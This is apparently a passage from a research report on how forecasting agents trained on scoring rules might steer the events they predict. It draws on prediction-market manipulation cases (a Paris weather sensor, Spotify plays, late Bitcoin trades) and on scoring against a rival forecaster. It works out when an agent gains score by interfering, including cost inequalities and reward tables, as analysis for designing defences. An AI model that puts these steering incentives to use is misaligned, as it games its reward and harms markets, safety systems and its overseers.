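Detecting a small effect takes many questions. If the agent steers one event in ten and raises its chance by 20 points, the average effect is only 2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, the developer needs about 10,000 questions in each group when the events are about as likely to happen as not. FutureWorld ends up with about 320 answered questions a day, so filling both groups would take roughly two months.

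The developer also has to keep the two groups separate. One email might affect several questions about the same company, so assigning whole companies to a group is safer than assigning individual questions. The developer also needs to count unresolved questions, because an agent that delays announcements would change which questions remain in the comparison.

A gap between the groups shows that the agent affects events, but not that training taught it to. To test whether training did, the developer can repeat the experiment with the agent as it was before training. If the untrained agent raises the rate of answers from 40 to 42 percent and the trained one raises it to 60, training accounts for 18 of the 20 points. The developer can also compare the trained agent with one that has the same tools but was trained only on resolved questions.

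Such an experiment on real companies or elections would let an agent interfere with them. Developers could use harmless events instead, such as whether volunteers who have agreed to take part will reply to a letter.

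## Three bets of 2026 whose outcome a bettor could change

Prediction markets already pay people to forecast events that some of those people can change. On Kalshi and Polymarket, a bettor buys Yes or No shares in an outcome, and each share on the winning side pays $1, so the price of a Yes share serves as the market's probability. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that, or who plans to make it happen, can profit by buying Yes.

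Three contracts from the first half of 2026 covered the temperature in Paris, the top song on Spotify and a lawsuit by an AI agent. One person or a small group could have changed the outcome of each. There is strong evidence that somebody interfered with the temperature reading and the song's play count, but nobody has shown that a bettor was responsible.

### A sudden warm evening in Paris

Polymarket runs a daily contract on the highest temperature in Paris. In early April 2026, Polymarket settled the contract using readings from the weather station that Météo-France, the national forecasting agency, operates at Charles de Gaulle airport.

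On 6 April the temperature there averaged about 18°C all afternoon. The reading then jumped to 22°C at around 7 p.m. and dropped back, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. It jumped again on 15 April. That day the reading reached a high of 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell slowly to 16.9°C, and then rose to 21.9°C within 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Humidity fell sharply at about the same time.

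Each jump set the day's high and paid people who had bet on an unusual outcome. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than 30 days old that bet $735 on an unexpectedly warm 6 April and won nearly $14,000, which implies a price of about 5 cents a share. On 15 April, another user turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22°C. The largest known win that day, more than $21,000, went to a trader who had bet that the high would not be 18°C. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount for Paris that month.

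Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport gendarmerie for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on an analysis of the sensor data. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, says that no neighbouring station recorded the jump. A real burst of warm air would probably have reached some of those stations too.

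The evidence for tampering is therefore good, but there is little evidence about who did it. People on a French weather forum suggested a hairdryer, but Kennedy and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed the cause. Reports from late April describe the investigation as under way and name no suspect. The winning bets don't show who was responsible either, because a winner might have tampered with the sensor, heard that someone else would, or happened to hold cheap shares that evening.

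Accounts of the case also disagree. DL News says the $14,000 bet was on 21°C, while Kennedy and colleagues say 22°C. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, dates the second jump to 19 April, but the station's data show it on 15 April. On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the sensor at Le Bourget, another airport. Mealha says it left the earlier results in place and refunded nobody.

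Bettors who had forecast the weather correctly lost money because the contract depended on the sensor's reading. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use these readings for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, and Hallali warned that errors in them can be dangerous. A bettor, or an agent that optimizes only its score, has no reason to take that danger into account.

### One day at the top of the Spotify chart

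Kalshi offered a contract for June 2026 on the question "Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?" (Garbage Day, *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans*). The contract resolved using Spotify's daily chart for the United States, so an artist needed only one day in first place. Trading on the contract totaled about $3 million, according to a Bloomberg figure in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026).

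Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" had been in the chart's top five for weeks without reaching first place. According to the security company Castle, bettors had earlier put his chances at roughly 2.5 percent. Between Sunday 28 June and Monday 29 June, plays of the song rose by nearly 70 percent, which moved it from fourth place to first, according to The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). Kalshi paid the people who had bet on Todd. On Wednesday 1 July, Spotify removed more than 500,000 plays that it said it did not believe came from genuine listeners, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026).

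The fullest account is *‘The Whistleblower’ Explains* (Davies, 2026), by a trader who lost money. Davies had bet against songs that seemed to have no chance, which he had thought nearly risk-free. He first became suspicious of two other songs. Plays normally fall from Saturday to Sunday, and that weekend they fell for 195 of the roughly 200 songs on the chart. But plays of "Man I Need" by Olivia Dean and "Janice STFU" by Drake rose, and all the extra plays came from the United States. One Polymarket account held more than 100,000 shares in Dean and more than 20,000 in Drake, although Davies concedes that this does not prove who was behind the plays.

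Davies warned Kalshi on Monday and asked it to delay payment. Neither song reached first place, but "Earrings" did the next day. He wrote to Kalshi again, pointing out that Polymarket did not offer a bet on Todd, so anyone betting on that song must have used Kalshi. Kalshi's head of enforcement replied that only Spotify could say whether the plays were genuine. Davies said that Kalshi paid out minutes later and that he lost $4,500.

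Davies also reports that the total value of open bets on "Earrings" rose from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the days before the surge, while bets on other unlikely songs did not rise similarly. This is the best public evidence linking the surge to bettors, but Davies has a stake in the claim because he wants his money back. He says Kalshi told him it saw no sign of traders benefiting suspiciously. Publicly, Kalshi has said only that it is in touch with Spotify and investigating.

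Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) describes users who allegedly manipulated Spotify's data for profit. Gil (2026) is more careful in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, writing that there is no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders and that Spotify did not confirm any connection to betting. There is also no suggestion that Todd or his team took part.

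Davies calculated that a rise as large as Monday's had a chance of about 1 in 77 octillion, assuming that daily changes in plays follow a bell curve. That assumption badly underestimates how often a song's plays jump for ordinary reasons, such as a popular video. Spotify's finding is much stronger evidence that the plays were artificial.

Gil and Davies disagree about what Spotify corrected. Gil reports that updated charts moved the song down to fourth. Davies says that Spotify removed the plays from the song's running total, which would have put it fourth, but never changes a daily chart after publishing it. If Davies is right, the chart for 29 June still shows "Earrings" in first place, and anyone who settled the question from that chart a month later would reach the same answer as Kalshi.

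### A lawsuit that only had to be filed

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. People can read it, but only agents are supposed to post. Polymarket soon offered a contract on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February.

The rules, which Struct reproduces on a page that tracks the contract's trades, required an official filing in a US court, with an AI agent associated with Moltbook as the plaintiff and a natural person as the defendant. The court did not have to recognise the agent as a person, because "the filing itself is sufficient". A human could file on the agent's behalf if the papers clearly named the agent as the plaintiff or the party whose interests were at stake. The suit would still count if the court threw it out or the plaintiff withdrew it. A human merely posing as an agent would not qualify.

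An AI system has no legal standing to sue, but the contract required only that somebody file a case, and even a hopeless case can be filed. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?*, an article on the news site Yellow, reports that traders noticed this and that the odds rose from 19 to 45 percent within a day. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, later put the odds at 70 percent and attributed them to the likelihood that a campaign group, researcher or law firm would engineer a test case.

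The contract gave people a reason to sue. At 19 cents, $100 of Yes shares would pay $526 if anyone filed, including the holder. At 70 cents, the same stake would pay only $143. A rising price leaves less profit for a newcomer who plans to buy shares and then file, though people who bought earlier still have the same reason to file.

An honest forecaster with no intention of suing would have to consider how many people knew the rule, held Yes shares or wanted publicity, and whether one of them would bother to go to court. The legal prospects of AI plaintiffs were almost irrelevant to the forecast.

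It also mattered who would judge whether an agent really belonged to Moltbook. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found exposed credentials that would have let outsiders pose as any agent on the site. A post there was therefore poor evidence that an agent had done anything. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* describes a viral post in which an agent announced that it had "filed a lawsuit" against its owner for emotional distress and unpaid overtime. The report names no court, and a post without a court filing would not have met the contract's terms.

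Struct's page on the contract does not give the official result, but the last trades it lists valued Yes shares at up to 99.9 cents, which suggests that Polymarket settled the contract as Yes or was about to. No known report identifies the case, the court or the person who filed, so it is impossible to say whether a bettor triggered the payout. The contract had drawn about $663,000 in trades from 1,372 traders.

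### Event, record and time

The three bets differ in what somebody had to change and for how long.

| Bet | What changed, or would have to | Could software do it alone? | How long the change had to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris temperature | The record: one sensor's reading, while the air outside stayed cool | Probably not, if the interference was physical | Minutes |
| Spotify number one | The record: a count of plays that no listener had chosen | Yes | One day's chart, until Kalshi paid |
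| Moltbook lawsuit | The event: a filing with a court | Perhaps; software can write the papers, but a court may require a person to sign them | No time at all after filing |

The Paris contract was so sensitive because it used the day's maximum temperature, which one brief reading can set. A 5°C error lasting half an hour would raise the day's average by only about 0.1°C. A maximum is also easier to raise than to lower, because somebody trying to lower it would have to keep the reading down through the whole warm part of the day.

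The other contracts had a similar bias. A song needed only one day at the top to count for the whole month, and the Moltbook contract needed only one filing anywhere in the country. Nobody who had bet on No could prevent every possible lawsuit. When a question has the form "Will this happen at least once?", Yes is usually much easier for a forecaster to bring about than No.

The distinction between event and record is less clear for Spotify than for Paris. Nobody would say that Paris was warm on the evening of 15 April, but "Earrings" did appear at number one. Its chart position was inaccurate only as a measure of what people had listened to. Artificial plays change the event if the question is about the chart, and only the record if it is about the public's taste, but a scoring rule applies in the same way to both questions.

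### How exposed other sources are

Many contracts depend on numbers that a website's users generate. Castle gives two examples from Polymarket. One is a bet on which streamer on the video site Twitch will be the most watched in July 2026, and it settles on total viewing hours over 30 days. The other is a bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, and it settles on which company is top of Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December. People produce that ranking by voting between the answers of two anonymous models. Artificial viewers on Twitch would have to make up the gap in a month's total viewing hours, while the Arena ranking matters only at the moment the bet settles.

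In both cases, a close contest is more vulnerable than a lopsided one because a small change can reverse the result. A small change may also be harder to notice. The changes in Paris and on Spotify were discovered because they were enormous. If the temperature had already been 21.4°C, a rise of a few tenths of a degree could have changed the outcome without anyone on a weather forum commenting on it.

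Other questions depend on one person's choice, such as FutureWorld's question about whether Google would say "Banana" on an earnings call. NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026) reports that bets of this kind are popular enough that US regulators began to review them in August 2026. In the same month, Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) announced a penalty against George Santos for trading on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Kalshi found that he had made $17,839.57, partly by issuing misleading statements about his plans. Unlike the three cases above, this one has a named trader and a finding against him.

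Bettors can also target news reports. An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes near Jerusalem, according to Insurance Journal. An agent with an email account could send a journalist similar messages, but to warm a sensor at an airport it would have to persuade someone to go there.

Interference by other people also affects forecasting agents that never interfere. An agent that gave Todd the market's 2.5 percent chance would have scored about 0.05 on the question, instead of the expected 0.98. One such question would barely affect training on thousands, but many would teach an agent that some kinds of charts and sensors produce unexpected results. That lesson would be correct, and it could later help an agent that was able to tamper with those records.

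A training system that settles questions quickly would miss many corrections. FutureWorld looks for answers about a day after the agent forecasts. If the agent had forecast on Monday evening which song would top the chart that Spotify published on Tuesday, FutureWorld would have recorded "Earrings" as the answer on Tuesday evening and rewarded the agent accordingly, the day before Spotify removed the plays.

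### What a scored agent would want instead

Bettors want money, but a forecasting agent pursues money only if its training or instructions give it a reason to, and it pursues a better score only if its training has made it do so. The three bets therefore show that there are ways to influence predicted events and that paid forecasters may use them, but they cannot show that an AI system would.

Even an agent that did pursue its score would choose different events to steer than a bettor would. A bettor can gain most by bringing about an unlikely outcome, because the shares are cheap and pay out many times the stake. Under the plain Brier score, an agent would gain most by steering an event with an even chance of happening. Training that compares rollouts can again favour steering towards an unlikely outcome, because the other rollouts' errors raise the agent's reward.

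The table assumes that somebody can make an outcome certain at no cost, and that the bettor buys $100 of shares at the starting price. In the last column, one rollout in a group of four interferes and reports a probability of 100 percent, while the other three report the original probability.

| Chance before interference | Bettor's profit | Gain in expected Brier score | Credit in a group of four |
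|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $100 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.19 (Moltbook, early on) | $426 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 (Paris, 6 April) | $1,900 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.025 (Spotify) | $3,900 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The profits are upper limits because a large purchase raises the price. Castle estimates that people who backed Todd could have made about 20 times their stake, or $2,000 on $100. The pattern would be the same at any realistic price. An agent with a plain Brier score would gain ten times as much from fixing an even-chance event as from fixing the Spotify chart. An agent whose training compares rollouts would gain more from the long shot, as the bettor would.

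Bettors have less reason to manipulate small markets, since nobody would pay for half a million artificial plays to win a few hundred dollars. But a training system like FutureWorld gives an obscure question the same weight as a famous one. Its agent could gain as much by changing a neglected web page that nobody had bet on as by changing a chart with $3 million bet on it, and fewer people would be watching the page.

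Human bettors also risk punishment. Météo-France went to the police within weeks, and Garbage Day notes that a man who used bots to play his AI-generated songs billions of times was found guilty of fraud in March 2026. Fines and prison would not deter an agent that responds only to its score, although its developer would have good reason to fear them.

These bets also don't show how often people interfere. Kalshi lists dozens of contracts on Spotify and Billboard charts, and its co-founder said in late April that trading in music contracts had passed $400 million for the year, according to Music Business Worldwide. Most of those contracts attracted no public suspicion, which could mean manipulation is rare or that most of it is too small to notice.

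Agents that trade are the most like bettors. If a developer gives an agent a betting account and rewards its profits, the agent gains from cheap shares just as a person does. If it can also run programs on the open internet, it could influence a chart like Spotify's.

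## Five-minute Bitcoin contracts and the rules for bettors who control outcomes

A bettor can change the result of a bet on an asset's price by buying or selling the asset. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied Polymarket's bets on whether Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. They found strong signs that some bettors traded Bitcoin in the last ten seconds to make their bets win. These signs largely disappeared after Polymarket changed how it settled the bets.

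### How the contract settles

Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026 and opens a new one every five minutes, day and night. An Up share pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the close is at least as high as at the open, and a Down share pays $1 otherwise. Until August, the opening and closing prices were each a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A large order on one exchange can move Chainlink's reading because traders who exploit price gaps between exchanges quickly spread the change to the others.

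In the median five-minute round, people traded about 105,000 shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Although the Bitcoin market is much larger, a manipulator has to outweigh only the last few seconds of trading in it, and the price has usually not moved far by then. The median change over five minutes was 0.066 percent.

### When moving the price is worthwhile

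Suppose a bettor holds N Up shares just before the close, and they have a chance π₀ of winning. She can raise that chance to π₁ by buying Q bitcoins at an average price a, which she later resells at a lower price v. Moving the price is worthwhile if

N(π₁ − π₀) > Q(a − v)

The left side is her expected gain on the bet, and the right side is her loss on the Bitcoin. The price she paid for the shares does not matter, because she has already spent that money. Dai and colleagues make the same comparison in their model for one share and one unit of the asset.

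For example, she might hold 10,000 shares with a 5 percent chance of winning. If she buys $1 million of Bitcoin and resells it for 0.05 percent less, she loses $500 plus trading fees. If the purchase raises her chance of winning to 35 percent, the expected payout from her shares rises by $3,000.

In the model, the manipulator bets in only some rounds, and she makes this late purchase only when the price has moved against her, since otherwise she would probably win anyway. The more often market makers (traders who continuously offer to buy and sell) expect late purchases to be manipulation, the less they raise the price in response. This hurts honest bettors too, because genuine late purchases also raise the price less. In one numerical example, an Up share that costs 50 cents has only a 47 percent chance of paying out.

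A short window helps the manipulator because the price has little time to move away from where it started. Suppose Bitcoin's price changes follow a bell curve and a manipulator can move the price by 3 basis points. In roughly 12 percent of five-minute rounds, the price would end within 3 basis points below its starting point, close enough for her to reverse the result. That falls to 7 percent over fifteen minutes and 0.7 percent over a day. Dai and colleagues prove that in their model this chance approaches zero as the window gets longer.

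### Late orders and overturned bets

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain. Dai and colleagues combined these records with Binance's trades and prices, split each five-minute round into ten-second segments, and compared the months before and after the contract's launch.

After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of a round rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the round. The surge was about 3.9 times as strong in the 6 percent of rounds that were still nearly even by Polymarket's prices. About a tenth of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, and about a quarter did in the nearly even rounds, whereas a move caused by real news would have reversed less.

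Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of rounds, 1,613 in all, with the largest final imbalance compared with earlier in the same round. They did not use the bet's price or result to choose them. The table shows how often the less likely side won when the late orders favoured it.

| Favourite's chance ten seconds before the close | Underdog's wins in normal rounds | Underdog's wins after large late orders in its favour |
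|---|---|---|
| 50–60 percent | 41.4 percent | 65.4 percent |
| 60–70 percent | 29.1 percent | 68.3 percent |
| 70–80 percent | 17.7 percent | 54.3 percent |
| 80–90 percent | 8.7 percent | 54.4 percent |
| 90–100 percent | 1.0 percent | 34.2 percent |

Large late orders would change results whatever the traders' motive. The most plausible innocent motive is hedging, since a firm that has sold many Up shares can limit its losses by buying Bitcoin. But such a firm would buy gradually as it sold the shares, and it would have almost nothing left to hedge once one side was nearly certain to win. Late orders still overturned a third of the bets that had reached that point.

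To find out who profited, Dai and colleagues looked for Polymarket accounts that had traded in at least five of the selected rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in the selected rounds, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and they roughly broke even in the other rounds. Some of the 821 may simply have been lucky, because the accounts were chosen partly for their profits. The Binance data do not identify traders, so nobody has shown that these accounts' owners placed the late orders.

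### Longer windows and average prices

Dai and colleagues propose giving the contract a longer window or settling it on an average price. To support the longer window, they cite Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which used the same price source. That contract raised the final imbalance on Binance by only about 7 percent, and the price did not reverse afterwards. But they measured this before the five-minute contract launched, when fewer traders may have known the trick. The bell-curve calculation also suggests that a longer window would reduce the effect by much less, so it may not explain the whole difference between the two contracts.

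The evidence for averaging is stronger because Polymarket tried it on the five-minute contract itself. Bloomberg reported the study's first version on 15 July, and two weeks later Polymarket announced that it would switch to averaging. Since 14 August, it has used prices averaged over 60 seconds. If the price moves only for the final ten seconds, the average moves by a sixth of that amount.

The bettor in the example would have to move the price six times as far in those ten seconds to move the average as much as before. If the price rises in proportion to her purchases, she must buy six times as much Bitcoin and lose six times as much on each coin. Her cost therefore rises 36-fold, from $500 to $18,000, which is more than the $3,000 she hopes to gain. Spreading her purchases over the whole minute would cost less, but Dai and colleagues found little evidence that manipulators did so.

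In the 79 days before the switch, underdogs with at most a 10 percent chance won 27.1 percent of the time after large late orders in their favour. In the 79 days from 14 August they won 2.5 percent of the time, close to the normal 2.0 percent. The accounts that had made $7.4 million in rounds with large late orders made $8,000 in such rounds after the switch. The extra late orders in nearly even rounds also disappeared, which worse luck would not explain, though it might explain the lower profits.

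### An agent that forecasts and trades

A forecasting agent that can trade may be able to influence the outcome it predicts, and the cost of doing so depends on how the question is written. "Will Bitcoin be higher at 12:05 than at 12:00?" and "Will its average price be higher in the minute before 12:05 than in the minute before 12:00?" take nearly the same knowledge to answer, but the second outcome costs much more to steer.

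An agent that gets only a Brier score gains when the result becomes more predictable, whichever side wins. If a point of score is worth W dollars to it, trading before it forecasts is worthwhile if

W[π₀(1 − π₀) − π₁(1 − π₁)] > Q(a − v)

Suppose late orders raise an underdog's chance of winning from 1 to 34 percent. A bettor with 10,000 shares in the underdog expects to gain $3,300, but a forecasting agent's expected score falls by 0.21. The agent would do better to back the favourite in a nearly even round. Late orders for the favourite were associated with a rise in its win rate from 59 to 77 percent, a change that would improve the agent's expected score by about 0.06.

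Training that compares rollouts could still reward backing the less likely outcome. If one rollout in a group of four raised that outcome's chance from 1 to 34 percent and reported 34 percent, while the other three still reported 1 percent, it would earn a credit of about 0.08.

The right side of the condition may not matter to the agent. If its developer pays for the trades but does not subtract the losses from the reward, trading is worthwhile for the agent whenever it improves the score, even if the developer loses $500 on a round and the agent gains 0.06 points.

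### What US exchanges may list

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes two of the principles that registered exchanges must follow. Core Principle 3 lets them list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and Core Principle 4 makes them responsible for preventing manipulation and disruptions to settlement.

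These principles bind Kalshi and Polymarket US, Polymarket's American exchange. Dai and colleagues studied trades on Polymarket's separate blockchain platform, so the best-documented manipulation happened outside the exchanges these principles govern. Most of Polymarket's trading takes place on its offshore venue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). However, Kalshi lists similar fifteen-minute contracts on cryptocurrencies, gold and silver.

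On 12 March 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding exchanges of their duties under Core Principle 3 (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory*, 2026). In June the commission proposed a rule on contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026), and asked for comments by 27 July. The rule would replace a blanket ban on these contracts with a review of each one (Cahill, *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets*, 2026). The commission would consider threats to market integrity, among other factors.

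For sports, the proposal favours contracts on combined results, such as final scores, over contracts on one person's actions. A player usually has more control over whether they commit a foul than over who wins the match. A contract on Bitcoin's price does not appear to fit any of the proposal's categories, so Core Principle 3 remains the more relevant test.

### Who may bet

The exchanges also restrict who may trade. Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* bars anyone who holds "a position of authority or influence sufficient to affect the outcome" and anyone trading at that person's direction. For example, a candidate may not bet on whether they will drop out of a race, but an amateur meteorologist may bet using their own weather model. In March 2026, Polymarket (2026) announced the same ban for its blockchain platform.

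Kalshi's *Prohibited and Unlawful Trading Activity* goes further and bars trading by anyone with "any influence, direct or indirect, on the outcome" and by employees of the organisation that supplies the result. Kalshi's *Stopping insider trading* describes a five-year ban on a candidate for governor of California after he traded on his own race.

Neither ban fits the Bitcoin case well. A trader with a million dollars can move the price for ten seconds without holding a "position of authority or influence" in the ordinary sense. Kalshi's wording would cover that trader, but taken literally it would also stop voters from betting on elections. Both exchanges separately prohibit market manipulation, and that rule fits the late orders better because it concerns traders' conduct rather than who they are.

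### Whether the rules reach an AI agent

The exchanges' pages do not mention AI agents. Kalshi checks the identity of everyone who opens an account, so it could trace an agent's trades to the account holder. Polymarket US requires its customers to supervise their "authorized users", but does not say whether software counts as one. Either exchange could probably suspend or fine the account holder for what an agent did.

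Liability under federal law is less certain. The Commodity Exchange Act, as quoted in Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, makes it unlawful for "any person, directly or indirectly" to use manipulative devices. In an insider-trading case under the Act, the CFTC must show that a person acted with "scienter", roughly intent or recklessness, according to Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026).

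An owner who told an agent to move the price would have intended to move it. A developer who only rewarded profits might not have intended that if the agent discovered the tactic on its own. The CFTC could still argue that the developer recklessly ignored a known danger, especially now that the Bitcoin study is public. No known case settles whether the developer, the account holder or anyone else would be liable.

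The exchanges' bans would also miss an agent that only forecasts. Such an agent could buy Bitcoin on Binance to improve its score on a Polymarket question without ever betting on Polymarket. The federal law might still apply, because it also covers sales of the commodity itself. But neither the exchanges' bans nor the rules on commodity trading would apply to a question that involves no trading, such as whether a company will answer an open letter.

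### Screening training questions

No known training environment for forecasting agents, including FutureWorld, screens out questions whose answers the agent could change. Afifi and colleagues filter questions by market price, which removes near-certain events but keeps those priced near 50%, where steering the outcome would improve a plain Brier score the most.

A developer could borrow either of the exchanges' approaches. It could follow Core Principle 3 and remove questions that are easy to steer, such as those that depend on a single price or one person's decision. But this would also remove many useful questions about companies and politicians. Or it could restrict the agent, as the exchanges restrict candidates. For instance, an agent could have no access to a trading account while it forecasts Bitcoin's price, but still use one for other tasks.

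The language model that screens FutureWorld's questions could also check whether an agent with a given set of tools could change the answer, or the record of it, before the deadline. The developer would have to repeat this check whenever it gave the agent a new tool.

Such a check could still miss some questions. It might well have approved the five-minute Bitcoin contract, because Chainlink's price combines many exchanges and so looks hard for one trader to move. The danger became clear only when Dai and colleagues examined the trades. A developer could therefore also test some approved questions by randomly blocking the agent's trades and comparing the results with and without them.

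## Scoring two forecasters against each other

A developer can change how forecasters are scored instead of screening questions or taking away tools. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes rewarding each forecaster with its own score minus a rival's. If both forecasters know the same things, neither gains by making events more predictable. An agent with tools can end this shared knowledge by taking actions its rival cannot see.

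### A hospital that acts on forecasts

In Hudson's decision problem, a principal chooses among several actions. She asks what would follow from each one and takes the action whose forecast she likes best. Nobody tests the forecasts for the other actions.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025), the version published at the AAAI conference on AI, gives the example of an intensive care unit. For one type of patient, the risk of death is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Suppose the hospital first asks for a single forecast and gives extra care if the forecast risk is above 70 percent. No forecast can then be accurate, as with the Covid forecast and social distancing. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, 0.87, by forecasting exactly 70 percent, which leaves the patient without extra care.

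If the hospital asks for a separate forecast for each action, a lone forecaster can still gain by lying about the action it wants rejected, as in Boeken and colleagues' example. The patient's risk of death is 20 percent with care and 90 percent without it. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.84, because the hospital gives the care. If the forecaster claims that care would raise the risk to 95 percent, the hospital withholds care and the forecaster expects a score of 0.91.

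Hudson builds on a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can fix this for a lone forecaster if the principal always takes the action that looks best. The hospital could add a bonus for survival, like the company's bonus for shipping on time, which would make the rule asymmetric. But it would then have to put a value on every outcome it cares about.

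### Subtracting the rival's score

Suppose that after the principal's choice the event has probability q, one forecaster has reported p for it and the other has reported r. Each expects a Brier score of 1 − q(1 − q) minus its own squared error, so the first forecaster's score minus the second's is on average

(r − q)² − (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which a lone forecaster could shrink by steering, cancels. If the rival is honest, r equals q, and the first forecaster can score at most zero, whichever action the principal takes.

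Suppose the hospital hires a second, honest forecaster and, for each action, believes whichever forecast is more favourable. If the first forecaster claims a 95 percent risk with care, the hospital believes the second forecaster's 20 percent and gives the care. The first forecaster's squared error is now 0.75², so it loses 0.56 points. It could still get the hospital to withhold care by claiming that the risk without care is only 10 percent, but it would lose 0.64 points for that lie.

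Older scoring rules use similar formulas. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* compares each forecaster's payment with the average payment to the others. The forecasting site Metaculus ranks tournament participants by a "peer score". Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes this as a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average for everyone on the question. Because that average includes the forecaster's own score, the result is Hudson's score multiplied by (N − 1)/N for N forecasters. The credit in AlphaBet's training has the same form.

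### What the theorem requires

Hudson's main theorem applies to two or more forecasters and rests on these assumptions:

- Every forecaster knows the true probabilities of the outcomes for every action.
- The principal can rank all the possible forecasts, and she has a way to break ties.
- For each action, she considers only the most favourable forecast, and she takes the action that then looks best.
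- Each forecaster earns a symmetric, strictly proper score minus the average of its rivals' scores.

The theorem concerns equilibria, in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In one equilibrium, every forecaster reports honestly. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action she would have chosen if she had known the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the actions she rejects, but small errors in those forecasts may go uncorrected.

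The proof first shows that an honest forecaster can expect to score at least zero, because no rival can expect to beat an honest report. The scores always add up to zero, so in equilibrium every forecaster expects exactly zero. If one forecaster makes a bad action look so good that the principal chooses it, another could report honestly on that action and expect to score above zero. The honest report wouldn't change the principal's choice, because she considers only the most favourable forecast. The original situation was therefore not an equilibrium. The same is true if a forecaster makes the best action look bad, because another can report honestly on it, get the principal to choose it and expect to score above zero.

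The principal can also average the forecasts if there are only two forecasters and her preferences meet a mild consistency condition. Hudson proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule gives these guarantees, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that both forecasters have equal knowledge. Suppose the hospital averages two forecasts, and the rival knows nothing and always says 50 percent. The rival gets a Brier score of 0.75 whatever happens, so subtracting it doesn't change the first forecaster's incentives. If the first forecaster is honest, its expected score is 0.84 − 0.75, or 0.09. If it instead claims that the risk with care is 95 percent, the average forecast is 72.5 percent with care and 70 percent without it. The hospital then withholds care, and the first forecaster's expected score rises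 to 0.16.

Existing competitions do not meet this assumption. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that professional forecasters have beaten the AI bots in its tournaments by a large margin in every season so far. Hudson worked on extending the theorem to forecasters with private information. In *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, his project page on the research-funding site Manifund, he judges that a solution probably does not exist without unrealistic further assumptions.

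### Experiments with a simulated principal

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated principal picked actions at random, but was more likely to pick those with better predicted outcomes. Other networks learned to forecast. Their training accounted for how a forecast would change the principal's choice, which gave them a direct incentive to manipulate it.

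The first experiment compared three kinds of training. One group of networks trained on the ordinary logarithmic score. A second group trained against exact copies of themselves. In the third group, each network made two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off some of its units, a technique called *dropout*, and the two forecasts were scored against each other.

The networks trained with the ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. In both competitive versions, accuracy and the principal's results kept rising. Hudson plots the results with error bars and calls the differences between ordinary and competitive training statistically significant, but gives no figures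 for their size.

The second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson retrained some with each kind of competition, and others with a method that ignores a forecast's effect on the principal's choice, much as training on historical data would. Competition between dropout forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more fully than this method did. Competition between exact copies worked about as well as the method, because the two adjust the network in nearly the same way.

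In the published version, Hudson suggests that the small differences between dropout forecasts helped because they gave the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get an action chosen. If so, training benefited from the same incentive that makes private information a problem. The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or added more forecasters. But the networks could influence the outcome only through the principal's choice, so the experiments do not test how a forecaster would use a tool such as email.

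### When one forecaster acts in secret

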